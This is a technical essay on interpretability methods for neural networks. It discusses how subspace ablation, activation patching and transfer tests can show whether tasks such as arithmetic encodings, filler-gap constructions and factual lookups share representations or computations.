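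The networks trained with max are also the most heavily selected. Riemenschneider and Frank needed 72 training runs to get 20 networks with at least 98% accuracy on every task in both languages, compared with 20 runs for addition alone. Most of the rejected networks missed the threshold only slightly, so selection probably doesn't explain the large difference in cosine.

The network normally has separate vectors for a number in a question and the same number in an answer, so it can renumber questions and answers differently. In a further test, Riemenschneider and Frank made each language use the same vectors for both. This makes 0 identifiable from addition alone, and the cross-readout of 0 rose to 85.6%, while that of other answers stayed at 1.3%.

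A cross-readout can also fail consistently. In nine of the 20 networks trained on subtraction, 0 was readable from one language to the other but not in reverse. In the direction that failed, about 95% of problems of the form a − a produced the same wrong number. The other language's tokens were evidently responding to a definite position in the wrong code rather than to noise.

### Deleting the other language's subspace

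Riemenschneider and Frank deleted the eight directions estimated from one language while the network solved problems in the other. They did this by setting the component inside the subspace to its average for the language under test, so the drop in accuracy can't come from deleting a constant, as it could in DecodeShare. They intervened at the equals sign, either just before the MLP block or at the end of the network. For comparison, they deleted the tested language's own subspace, the same language's subspace from an independently trained network, and random subspaces of the same dimension. The table shows the loss of accuracy on addition, in percentage points.

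| Subspace deleted | Trained on addition: before MLP | Trained on addition: at the end | Trained on addition and max: before MLP | Trained on addition and max: at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own language | 95.8 | 99.2 | 98.4 | 98.4 |
| Other language | 92.8 | 98.9 | 98.3 | 97.9 |
| Independent network | 0.1 | 0.1 | 11.4 | 22.9 |
| Random | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10.0 | 23.4 |

Deleting the other language's subspace does almost as much damage as deleting the tested language's own. The damage is nearly the same whether the two languages' codes match (cosine 0.843) or not (cosine 0.015). Ablation therefore can't rule out that the languages share a subspace but use different codes in it. Someone who had only the subspace overlap and the ablation losses would probably conclude that the two languages represent their answers in the same way.

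At the end of the network, the ablation result follows almost directly from the overlap. The answers vary along only eight to ten directions, so deleting eight that nearly coincide with them must erase most of the answer. The earlier ablation is more informative because it comes before the MLP block computes its part of the addition.

The two controls are more similar than they look, because each network learns its own directions. A subspace from an independent network therefore overlaps the original one by only 0.216, about as much as a random subspace does. Neither control removes the same amount of activation as the main ablation. In the networks trained with max, even the controls lower performance by an average of about 23 points at the end of the network, so addition seems more fragile there. The size of the drop varies widely between networks.

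The difference in codes does affect what transfers between languages. Riemenschneider and Frank froze the networks and trained two classifiers on one language, one to detect a sum of 0 and the other a sum of 1. They then tested both on the other language, where guessing would give 50%. In networks trained only on addition, both classifiers scored 50.2%. In networks trained on addition and subtraction, the scores were 85.7% for 0 and 50.5% for 1, and with max they were 75.9% and 73.5%. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) describes a similar gap between necessity and transfer for attention heads.

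### Whether the languages share an algorithm

The languages may share a computation even when the answers are unreadable. Suppose the five-number network has a single adder, and the tokens of language 2 enter it under the renumbering described above. Then 3 + 4 in language 2 reaches the adder as 2 + 4. The adder returns 1, and the output tokens of language 2 translate 1 back into 2, the right answer. Both languages would use the same computation and differ only in how they label its inputs and outputs. The subspace would be a shared container that also holds the result of a shared computation.

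The ablation results would also fit a network with two adders, one for each language, in different MLP neurons that write along the same eight directions. Riemenschneider and Frank note that their frequency analysis doesn't establish that the languages use the same frequencies or identical circuits.

The languages very probably use the same kind of algorithm, since both depend on a few frequencies, as the clock method predicts. *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (2026) argues that even Clock and Pizza networks, which researchers had thought used different methods for modular addition, implement the same one. But two copies of an algorithm can run separately, so damage to one need not affect the other.

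Comparing the two languages' frequencies would help show whether the model has one adder or two. If language 2 enters a single adder with each number multiplied by k, its frequencies will be k times those of language 1, modulo 113. With k = 2, for example, frequencies of 3, 10 and 41 in language 1 would appear as 6, 20 and 82 in language 2. Two independently chosen sets of five frequencies would match for some k less than once in 60,000 cases. A more direct test would be to silence the MLP neurons that matter most to language 1 and see whether the model can still add in language 2.

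A single adder seems more likely. Training penalised large weights, and one adder probably incurs a smaller penalty than two. Each language also depends on the other's directions even at the input to the MLP block. Neither point is strong evidence, and two adders could still share that input.

### Independent quantities in perpendicular subspaces

*Transformers learn factored representations* describes the opposite case, in which the subspaces barely overlap. The training data come from five independent hidden processes. At each step, three of the processes each emit one of three symbols, and the other two each emit one of four. Each combination of five symbols is encoded as a single token, giving 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 tokens, plus a start marker. The token itself doesn't show which symbols it combines.

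To predict the next token, a network has to estimate the current state of each process from the tokens so far. Each estimate varies in two dimensions, so five separate estimates need ten. A joint estimate, which would also track how the processes relate to one another, needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242. After training, 11 dimensions contained 95% of the variance in the activations, so the networks had learned to track the processes separately.

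The researchers found the subspace for each process by varying its symbols while holding those of the other four fixed. During training, the two leading directions for each process became nearly perpendicular to those for the others. The separation is approximate, since the dimensions needed for each process add up to 14, but all five together need only 12. Someone who measured only this overlap might assume the network has separate machinery for each process.

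### One attention head for several subspaces

Attention makes that assumption unsafe. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, write what a head adds to the residual stream at position d as

update(d) = Σₛ A(d, s) v(s),

where the sum runs over the current position and all earlier ones. The attention weight A(d, s) is a single number, but v(s), the information the head carries from position s, is a whole vector. That vector can have a component in each of several perpendicular subspaces. One weight then moves evidence about several processes at once, without mixing it.

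The number of heads needed depends on how quickly old evidence loses its value. Piotrowski and colleagues trained small transformers on a three-state process that moves from its current state to each of the other two with probability x at every step. A token seen n steps earlier should count in proportion to (1 − 3x)ⁿ, and the attention weights followed this pattern closely. If x = 0.1, a token's influence falls by 30% with each step. A transformer could in principle use the same head for two independent processes with this value of x, because both need the same weights.

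If x is greater than 1/3, then 1 − 3x is negative, and a token's influence changes sign with every step. Attention weights cannot be negative, so one head cannot produce this pattern. Piotrowski and colleagues found that single-head networks predicted such sequences less well. With two heads, one supplied the positive contributions and the other the negative ones.

*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, presented at ICML 2026, extends this work to transformers that track several independent processes in perpendicular subspaces. Some heads specialised in one process, some combined with others to update one process, and some contributed to several. The arrangement depended on how influence decays in each process, on the number of heads and on the course of training. Correct prediction determines only the sum of what the heads write into each subspace, so the heads can divide the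 work in many ways.

The paper therefore introduces effective subspace attention, a number that combines the heads' attention weights with what the heads write into a given subspace. In a simplified version, the effective weight for process i is

Eᵢ(d, s) = Σₕ Aₕ(d, s) gₕᵢ,

where gₕᵢ gives the strength and sign with which head h writes evidence into the subspace for process i. Suppose two heads both write into the subspaces for processes 1 and 2 with strength 1, except that head 2 writes into the subspace for process 2 with the opposite sign. The effective weight is then the sum of the two attention weights for process 1 and their difference for process 2.

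| Tokens back | Head 1 | Head 2 | Process 1 (sum) | Process 2 (difference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.150 | 0.250 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.075 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

Together, the two heads give process 1 a weight that halves with each step, and process 2 a weight that halves and changes sign with each step. The two processes need these patterns if 1 − 3x is 0.5 for process 1 and −0.5 for process 2. Neither head's weights show a clear pattern alone.

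In this example, deleting the subspace for either process leaves the estimate for the other intact, so the subspaces show a double dissociation. However, removing either head disturbs both estimates. The lack of overlap between the subspaces shows that the network stores the two estimates separately, but not that it uses different parts to compute them.

Whether these heads carry out a shared computation depends on how we define the term. They collect evidence from the same earlier positions for both processes, but evidence about process 1 does not affect the network's estimate for process 2. The sharing still matters for editing the network, because changing where a head attends would alter both estimates.

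*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) gives another example of a single operation acting in several subspaces. Each of its networks has only one useful attention layer, and the attention weights depend only on position. This layer averages two tokens within each of several subspaces, and the token embeddings distinguish the variables.

It is harder to tell how common this is in language models, because nobody knows beforehand which quantities they track. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits a language model's attention weights into subcomponents that seem to have specific roles. Most of the subcomponents that determine where the model attends have non-zero weights in every head of their layer, which the paper treats as weak evidence that heads compute jointly. If so, the head in layer 15 of Llama-3.2-3B that attends to digits, truth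 values and names may perform only part of an operation it shares with other heads.

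## Patching one sentence construction with another

In the arithmetic networks that learned two languages, deleting the shared subspace did the same damage whether or not the languages used the same code in it. Patching a value from one task into another can distinguish these cases because that value implies a particular answer.

### Interchange accuracy

The sentence "I know who the man liked" is complete, so a model should predict a full stop next. "I know that the man liked" still needs an object, such as "him". Suppose a unit direction a seems to carry this difference at the word "the". If the component along a is 3 in the "who" sentence and −1 in the "that" sentence, patching this component from the first into the second adds 4a to the activation and changes nothing else. If the model uses this direction to track whether the object has already appeared, it should now predict a full stop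 after "I know that the man liked".

Interchange accuracy is the share of sentence pairs in which the patched model gives the answer that fits the donor sentence. To test transfer, the researcher keeps the direction and changes the sentences. "It was the boy that the man liked" is complete, while "It was clear that the man liked" needs an object. The researcher can patch between these two sentences, or take the value along the direction in "I know who", which is 3, and write it into "It was clear that". Only the second patch tests whether two constructions use the same code, because the first stays within one construction.

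Background damage can explain a fall in accuracy because any wrong answer counts as a failure. It is a less plausible explanation for high interchange accuracy, because the patched model must predict a full stop when the donor lacks an object and an object when the donor needs one. A patch that only made the model favour full stops would succeed in one direction and fail in the other.

Measuring a change in log odds instead makes background damage harder to rule out. Suppose the log odds in the unpatched model are 4 in favour of the recipient's answer. Damage that makes the two answers equally likely shifts the log odds by 4 towards the donor's answer, in either patching direction. This would look like a partial success, even though the donor's answer never became the more likely one.

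### Seven constructions with a missing object

*Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) tested transfer between sentences where an object appears earlier than usual. In "I know who the man liked", "who" is the filler, and the empty place after "liked" is the gap. Linguists largely agree that these constructions have much in common, even when they look quite different. The table gives one pair for each construction, with the expected next word in brackets.

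| Construction | With a filler | Without a filler |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded question, "know" type | I know who the man liked (.) | I know that the man liked (him) |
| Embedded question, "wonder" type | I wonder who the man liked (.) | I wonder if the man liked (him) |
| Direct question | Who did the man like (?) | Did the man like (him) |
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked (was) | The boy and the man liked (him) |
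| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked (.) | It was clear that the man liked (the boy) |
| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked (was) | That the man liked (it) |
| Topicalisation | Actually, the boy the man liked (.) | Actually, the man liked (the boy) |

The experiments used distributed alignment search to learn one direction for each layer and word position in Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Some directions were trained on a single construction and others on all the constructions except one. The training and test sentences did not overlap.

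Their score is the change in the log odds of the donor's answer over the recipient's, and at each position they report the layer where this change is largest. One of their illustrations copies a value from an embedded question into a cleft. However, they describe drawing the test sentences from one construction at a time, so the scores apparently come from swaps within task B. This matters less here than in the eight-dimensional arithmetic subspaces, because a yes-or-no variable can be encoded on a single line in only a few ways. The two constructions could still use opposite ends of the line for "filler".

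The table below shows the average scores that their regression implies for the 1.4-billion-parameter model. Each direction comes from six constructions. "Animacy" refers to whether the missing object is a person ("who") or a thing ("what").

| Position patched | Trained construction, same animacy | Trained construction, other animacy | Held-out construction, same animacy | Held-out construction, other animacy |
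|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler | 4.04 | 1.16 | 1.98 | 0.54 |
| "the" | 3.97 | 2.55 | 2.45 | 1.83 |
| Noun | 2.99 | 1.59 | 1.95 | 0.95 |
| Verb | 11.55 | 7.09 | 10.83 | 6.77 |

At "the", patching along a direction fitted without examples of the test construction still changes the log odds by 2.45, which multiplies the odds of the donor's answer by about 12. This is probably the best evidence in the study, because the answer is still two words away and "the" is the same word in both sentences, so any difference in its activation must come from earlier words. The scores at the verb are much higher, but the model predicts the answer there, so a direction could work just by promoting one kind of next word.

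Changing "who" to "what" reduces the patch's effect at the filler more than changing the construction does, so the direction learned there seems to depend partly on the particular word. Boguraev and colleagues compare this to a finding in psychology that people reuse a sentence structure more readily when some of the words are repeated.

### What the controls rule out

Boguraev and colleagues used two unrelated tasks as controls, subject–verb agreement ("The boy/boys that the man liked is/are") and verbs that do or don't take an object ("Yesterday some man ran/liked"). Filler-gap directions had significantly less effect on both controls at every position in the single-clause sentences and at nearly every position in the longer ones.

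The verb control is meant to rule out transfer based only on the answers, since it also contrasts a full stop with an object, but it can do so only at the verb. The words before "ran" and "liked" carry no information about which verb is coming, so swapping activations there would have little effect even if the direction did nothing except promote full stops. The agreement control has a similar limit. Both of its sentences contain a filler, so they may hardly differ along the direction, and a patch that hardly changes the activation can't reveal general damage.

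The variety of expected continuations is more reassuring, because a direction that only promoted full stops could not explain the results. Embedded questions continue with a full stop and pseudo-clefts with "was", yet transfer into pseudo-clefts was particularly strong. A direction that suppressed objects could explain this, but suppressing the object is a large part of recognising a gap.

Transfer was also stronger between constructions that linguists consider similar. At "the", pairs with the same type of filler scored about 2.1 higher in log odds than pairs with different types, after controlling for three other similarities. Transfer from single-clause sentences was weaker when the test sentence had a second clause, as in "I know who the nurse said that the man liked". The directions worked up to "nurse", lost much of their effect at "said" and recovered it only gradually by "liked".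 They were expected to work at first, because nothing before "said" shows that a second clause is coming.

### A patch that works through an unused route

The main objection to all such experiments is that a patch can succeed through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, by Makelov, Lange and Nanda, describes a toy network in which an input x sets three hidden units to (x, 0, x). The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it equals x. The first unit varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and the second is always 0, though changing it would change the output. The table shows the results of patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1.

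| Part patched | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| All three units | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Unit 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Direction halfway between units 1 and 2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Neither unit 1 nor unit 2 can change the output alone. However, the two inputs differ along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 because of unit 1, and the patch writes half of that difference into unit 2. The network then returns 5, although unit 3, which normally carries the signal, still holds 1.

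Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in GPT-2 Small on the IOI task, where the model must choose between two names. The patch was meant to reverse which name came first. One measure is the share of the model's preference for the correct name that the patch removes. A value above 100% means the preference reverses on average.

| Part patched | Preference removed | Interchange accuracy |
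|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that affects nothing | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the mover heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching along the learned MLP direction removes almost half of the preference, although patching the whole MLP activation slightly strengthens it. Removing the part of the direction that doesn't affect later layers also eliminates most of the effect. The residual-stream direction does much better on both checks. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend looking for subspaces in the residual stream, which every update at a token position passes through.

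### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard these results as facts about how networks represent information. They argue that removing the part of a direction that doesn't affect the output can also make the correct direction look wrong. In the toy network, unit 3 does carry the signal. The part of its direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this part alone gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

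That number depends on the length of the vector. If we rescale (0, 0.4, 0.2) to length 1, as patching along a direction normally requires, the output is 5 and unit 3 passes. But the direction halfway between units 1 and 2 then passes too, because the part that affects the output is the same for both. So the check can't distinguish the right direction from the wrong one in this network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in the toy example, because rotating the hidden units can exchange the two roles. They think it is meaningful in a language model, where attention heads and MLP blocks do different jobs.

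Wu and colleagues also consider an interchange accuracy of 4.2% a failure to find anything, because GPT-2 gets 91.6% of the IOI prompts right. They point out that lowering an answer's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the model's preference for it without changing the model's choice. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several parts usually contribute to one answer, so a part that shifts the preference by half could still matter. They found an even stronger direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, which suggests that the direction's effect doesn't depend on what the MLP has learned.

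A second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, is weaker evidence because its direction was learned from a single pair of facts and tested on the same pair. Wu and colleagues say such a direction may have been fitted only to return the donor's answer. The two groups agree more closely on the residual stream, where Wu and colleagues obtained an interchange accuracy of about 70% on the IOI task.

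### Learned directions that outdo the whole activation

Patching the residual stream doesn't remove the problem entirely. In the GPT-2 results, one learned direction has a higher interchange accuracy than the whole activation that contains it. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, show that this is common and trace it to how researchers train the directions. If a small change in the activation is Δ and the output responds most strongly along w, patching everything changes the output by about wᵀΔ, while patching along a direction d changes it by about

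(wᵀd)(dᵀΔ).

If Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), patching the whole activation has an effect of 1, but patching only along the direction midway between Δ and w has an effect of 1.207. The effect is larger because this patch also changes the second coordinate, which changing the input never does. If w = (0, 1) instead, patching the whole activation has no effect, while patching along the midway direction has an effect of 0.5. Makelov and colleagues describe this second case.

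Tanyel and Ayvaz compared learned directions with whole-activation patches at 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region in six small models, and the directions had significantly larger effects at 16,489. In one film-review task, patching the whole activation at the verb produced 9% of the effect of changing the input, while the learned direction produced 86%. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained directions just before the output to match the natural effect instead of making the donor's answer as likely as possible.

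These results matter for the filler-gap study, which used the kind of training that produces the excess and then picked the layer with the largest effect. Boguraev and colleagues report no whole-activation patches for comparison, so some of their scores may reflect effects larger than any the model produces normally. Liu and Chen rarely detected abnormal activity behind successful patches in two Pythia models that the filler-gap study also used, which is somewhat reassuring, although they tested different tasks.

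Testing on another task also offers some protection against a misleading direction, which can transfer only if its unused part also varies with B's inputs and its normally inactive part also pushes towards B's answer. If B's two inputs had the same value in unit 1 of the toy network, patching along the misleading direction would have no effect. Consistent with this, Tanyel and Ayvaz report that the excess just before the output often disappears when the test sentences use a different construction or template.

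A patch can transfer well between constructions even when the model does not use part of the patched direction, if that part is common to the constructions. For example, a model might represent the presence of a filler along the same direction in every construction, even though no later layer uses that direction. A learned direction could combine this direction with one that suppresses objects, and the patch would transfer well. The constructions would then share a representation of fillers, but the transfer would not be evidence that the model uses it.

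Transfer can also look too weak when a direction has a larger effect than whole-activation patching on the construction it was learned on. Suppose whole-activation patching changes the log odds by 3 in both constructions, and a direction learned on A changes them by 6 on A and 3 on B. The direction's effect on B is only half its effect on A, even though it reproduces the full effect of whole-activation patching on B.

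### Transfer above 0.8

According to Mechanistic Validity, tasks A and B "share a causal encoding" if a subspace learned on A has an interchange accuracy above 0.8 on B. The same entry includes the warning that this transfer test can't establish whether the result reflects reuse or coincidental geometric overlap. The warning is justified because an accuracy of 0.8 means different things in different experiments.

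The size of the subspace matters most. Suppose B's two inputs differ only along one direction, with values of −1 and +1, and the model's answer depends on the sign. Patching a random k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional stream moves the value from −1 to about −1 + 2k/d. When k is well above d/2, the sign changes almost every time, and a subspace unrelated to either task scores close to 1. Such a coincidence is much less likely with a small subspace and very unlikely with a single direction.

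The choice of pairs also affects the score. If a task has two equally common answers and researchers pair inputs at random, half of the donors have the same answer that the model already gives. A patch that does nothing then scores 0.5, and a patch can reach 0.8 by succeeding on only 60% of the pairs in which the answer should change.

The rule can also be too strict. The residual-stream direction in GPT-2 scored 74.8% on the task it was trained on, so it would fall below the threshold even without transfer to another task. Patching the whole residual stream scored only 54.8%. A transfer score is easier to interpret beside the scores for the whole activation, a subspace learned on B itself and a subspace learned on an unrelated task. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) makes a related comparison, reporting only how far a learned subspace's score exceeds that of a patch not presented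 as the model's mechanism.

### When transfer works only one way

If a subspace learned on construction A works on construction B, but one learned on B doesn't work on A, Mechanistic Validity concludes that A's subspace contains B's. This is possible when A's subspace has more dimensions. Containment can't explain the asymmetries in the filler-gap study, where every subspace is a single direction, because one line can contain another only if they are the same line.

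Boguraev and colleagues suggest that the model processes rare constructions using mechanisms it developed for common ones. In a corpus of 16,622 sentences, they counted 504 relative clauses and 308 embedded questions, but only 20 clefts and 6 pseudo-clefts. Rarer constructions tended to receive more transfer, and more common ones tended weakly to provide more. But topicalisation, which is as rare as the pseudo-cleft, received little transfer, and relative clauses provided little. Boguraev and colleagues attribute both exceptions to these constructions' differences from the others. That is plausible, but with only seven constructions, the effects of frequency and similarity are hard to separate.

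The scaling of the scores could produce some of the asymmetry. Each score is divided by the direction's score on the constructions it was trained on, not by the best score for the construction under test. Suppose a direction trained on direct questions scores 4 on questions, a direction trained on pseudo-clefts scores 8 on pseudo-clefts, and each scores half as much on the other construction as the direction trained on it. The question direction then scores 4 on pseudo-clefts, for a ratio of 4/4 = 1, while the pseudo-cleft direction scores 2 on questions, for a ratio of 2/8 = 0.25. Transfer to pseudo-clefts would look stronger only because their log odds move more easily.

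Transfer can be asymmetric even when two tasks use the same computation. Suppose the output equals the first coordinate in both tasks, A and B. A's inputs differ by (2, 0), and B's differ by (2, 2) because B's sentences also vary in something irrelevant. A method that learns the direction of the difference finds (1, 0) for A and (1, 1)/√2 for B. Patching along A's direction changes the output by 2 on both tasks. Patching along B's direction changes it by 2 on B but only by 1 on A, because A's inputs don't differ in the second coordinate.

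Patching that works in only one direction can still reflect a real dependence, in which one task uses the other's computation and adds a step, as repeating a string includes copying it. To support that explanation, researchers would need to show that the asymmetry remains after they scale each score by what is achievable on the receiving task and match the inputs on irrelevant features.

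## Which pattern of effects would show shared computation

A complete test needs both ablation and patching, because two tasks can depend on the same directions and still use different codes in them. It also needs other tasks to compare with A and B, and other ablations to compare with deleting the overlap.

Suppose we suspect that a language model works out which country a landmark is in and uses the result in two tasks. Task A is to name the main language spoken near the landmark, and task B is to name the capital of its country. The answers are "Japanese" and "Tokyo" for Mount Fuji, and "Italian" and "Rome" for the Leaning Tower of Pisa. The model might instead have learned each answer separately, without using the country.

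### Five tasks and five ablations

Task C also needs the country but has a different answer format, such as choosing between "(a) Italy" and "(b) Japan". Task D has the same format as A but doesn't need the country of a landmark. It could ask which language the word "tsunami" comes from. The answer is again "Japanese", so an ablation that only stopped the model from naming languages would harm D as much as A. D's prompts should also be about as hard for the intact model as A's. The fifth task is to predict the next token in ordinary text, which rarely depends on where a landmark is.

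C is necessary because two tasks may have little in common except their format. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) gave four Llama and Qwen models examples of a relation, such as pairs of opposites, in open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. They summed the outputs of the attention heads with the largest effect on the answers. For the same relation, the resulting vectors were nearly perpendicular across the two formats. In one test, the prompt mixed pairs of opposites with English-to-French translations and ended with "salty". Adding the multiple-choice vector for opposites should have favoured "sweet", but in Llama 3.1 70B it mainly raised the probability of an opening bracket, by 53 percentage points.

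The same heads mattered in both formats, which makes C harder to interpret. Deleting directions estimated from open-ended tasks could leave performance on a multiple-choice task intact even if the model uses the same heads for both. So although a loss on C supports shared computation, the lack of one doesn't rule it out.

Researchers would sort the directions in the subspaces of A and B into A-only, B-only and shared groups, and ablate each group separately. Each ablation would replace components with their averages for the task, which leaves constant activations in place. A fourth ablation would remove other directions with the same energy, measured as the average squared distance from the mean. A fifth would remove known background directions, such as those that vary most across unrelated texts. Ablating these separately shows the effect of general damage and avoids the risk of discarding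 a widely used computation by subtracting them from the overlap beforehand.

The table shows the losses we would expect if A and B share a computation.

| Directions ablated | A | B | C | D | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-only | large | small | small | possible | small |
| B-only | small | large | small | small | small |
| Shared | large | large | large | small | small |
| Matched for energy | small | small | small | small | small |
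| Known background | large | large | large | large | large |

D might suffer from the A-only ablation because those directions could help the model name languages.

The energy-matched control may do so little damage that it can't show how D would respond to a more severe ablation. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) addressed a similar problem in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. They searched 5,000 random sets of three attention heads and kept the 16 that best matched the heads under study on three measures: depth in the model, harm to the task when removed, and how far removal shifted the model's output. Here, researchers could adjust the background ablation until it harms A as much as the shared ablation does, then compare the losses on D.

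### What each explanation predicts

The A-only, B-only, energy-matched and background ablations test whether the method can cause selective damage. Their results should be much the same whether the overlap is a shared computation, a shared container or background. Ablating and patching the shared directions should distinguish these three explanations.

In the patches below, the donor is a task A prompt about Mount Fuji. The recipient prompts for tasks B and C are about the Leaning Tower of Pisa, and the one for task D asks about the origin of the word "pizza".

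| Test on the shared directions | Shared computation | Shared container | Background directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation, A and B | large losses | large losses | large losses |
| Ablation, C | large loss | depends on where C stores its value | large loss |
| Ablation, D | small loss | small loss, unless D uses the container too | large loss |
| Ablation, ordinary text | small loss, mainly near landmarks | small loss | large loss throughout |
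| Patch from A into B | "Rome" becomes "Tokyo" | no orderly change | "Rome" remains |
| Patch from A into C | "Italy" becomes "Japan" | no orderly change | "Italy" remains |
| Patch from A into D | "Italian" remains | "Italian" remains, unless D uses the container too | "Italian" remains |

Using dozens of countries makes the patching test stricter. If A and B each stored a yes-or-no value along one line, their codes would agree by chance about half the time, whereas chance agreement across dozens of countries would be very unlikely.

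### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Each loss is a drop in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of the right answer. A loss of 3.0 divides the odds by about 20, which would reduce a probability of 95% to just under 50%.

| Result for the shared directions | Shared computation | Background directions | Shared container |
|---|---|---|---|
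| Loss on A | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Loss on B | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Loss on C | 2.5 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| Loss on D | 0.2 | 3.1 | 0.2 |
| Mean of A, B and C, minus D | 2.6 | −0.2 | 2.1 |
| Patches from A into B that give the donor's capital | 80% | 1% | 3% |
| Patches from A into B that leave the answer unchanged | 12% | 97% | 25% |

A's loss is the same in every column, and so is B's, so these losses alone can't distinguish the explanations. Comparison with D identifies the background explanation. The mean of the other three losses minus D's loss is (3.0 + 2.8 + 2.5)/3 − 0.2 ≈ 2.6 for shared computation and (3.0 + 2.8 + 2.9)/3 − 3.1 = −0.2 for background directions.

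The shared container and the shared computation give identical results on A, B and D. The container's loss on C is smaller here, but it could also have been 2.5 if C stored its value in the same directions. Patching from A into B distinguishes the two cases. Researchers should also patch between two B prompts, which use the same code. If those patches succeed 85% of the time, a 3% success rate from A into B can't be due to a patch that is too weak to change the answer.

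### Ablating at several strengths

Partial ablation removes only a fraction α of the variation:

h′ = h − αQQᵀ(h − μ).

Researchers could set the ablation strength α to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If performance on task A falls steadily as α increases while performance on task D holds, the ablation is probably removing something that task A uses. If performance on every task collapses at the same α, the ablation may have put the model into an abnormal state.

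Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, show that the strength of an ordinary ablation can vary widely. They pair a true statement with a false version and measure each intervention's dose on a scale set by a neuron's activations on the two statements. The original activation is +1, the activation on the other statement is −1, and the midpoint is 0. If a neuron has an activation of 5 on the true statement and 3 on the false one, setting it to zero on the true statement gives a dose of −4, far outside the range between the two statements. Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average, but the dose can be large for pairs whose activations differ little.

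On a true-or-false task in four models, the effects of many later directions changed almost linearly as the dose went from +1 to −1. Lines fitted to three doses explained 65 to 91% of the variance at the doses in between, depending on the model. Beyond −1, the response levelled off, so the effect of a very large dose may be a poor guide to the size of a smaller dose's effect.

The same ablation can also change A's activations more than D's. If D's activations hardly vary along the shared directions, replacing them with their average barely changes them, and performance on D would hold up even if D were easily disrupted. The patch from A into D is a harder test because it writes A's values into those directions. Researchers should report how far each ablation moves the activations in each task.

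### Comparing losses on different tasks

An ablation can look selective when measured by accuracy or probability even if it isn't. Suppose an ablation lowers the log-odds of a correct answer by 2 on both A and D. If A starts with log-odds of 5, its probability of a correct answer falls by four percentage points, from 99% to 95%. If D starts with log-odds of 1, its probability falls by 46 points, from 73% to 27%.

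Log-odds are usually the better choice near the top or bottom of the scale, but they don't fully solve the problem. A model that guesses between two options has log-odds of 0, so forgetting the country can lower C only from 95% to 50%, a loss of about 2.9 in log-odds. In an open-ended task, the log-odds can fall much further. Pedersen, Kellen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Discourse on measurement* that some conclusions from single and double dissociations depend on how researchers represent what they are measuring.

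A reversal is much harder to attribute to the scale. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times*, a paper on measurement in psychology, explains that a suitable rescaling can remove any interaction in which the lines on a graph don't cross, but not one in which the order reverses. Suppose that, in the invented example, ablating the background at half strength harms A by 1.5 and D by 1.6. Deleting the shared directions harms A more (3.0) but D less (0.2). Any rescaling that keeps better scores above worse ones preserves this reversal.

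If researchers run each ablation at several strengths, they can plot the scores on task A against the scores on task D. If both scores depend only on the amount of general damage, all the points should lie on a single curve, with both tasks getting worse together. Psychologists call this state-trace analysis. *Evidence for a multidimensional account of cognitive and affective theory of mind* applies it to how people understand others' thoughts and feelings, and notes that an ordinary dissociation is neither necessary nor sufficient for inferring more than one underlying variable.

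Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, proposed looking instead for a reversed association, in which two tasks change together across some conditions and in opposite directions across others. The invented example would produce one, because strengthening the background ablation harms both A and D, whereas switching from the half-strength background ablation to the shared one makes A worse and D better.

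### Checking the errors, the prompts and the overlap

The wrong answers can show what the model has lost. If the ablation removes the country, the model should still answer A with a language and B with a city, but often the wrong ones. Background damage is more likely to produce answers of the wrong kind, such as a stray bracket. *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (2026) reports that in stroke patients, errors of sound and errors of meaning are associated with damage to different pathways. Errors of meaning on two language tests were associated with damage to nearly the same regions. Similar kinds of errors on A and B would likewise be better evidence of a common cause than similar error rates.

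Researchers should estimate the subspaces and choose the layer and strength on one set of prompts, then test on prompts with different landmarks and wording. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) made such choices on 1,000 prompts and tested on 2,000 others. Researchers should not use C and D to select the directions, because the test depends on predicting what will happen to them. Testing on new prompts for the same task may not be enough. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* identified sets of attention heads whose removal made a model's output look aphasic. The sets for two tasks had some heads in common, but a set that caused one type of aphasia on one task rarely caused it on the other.

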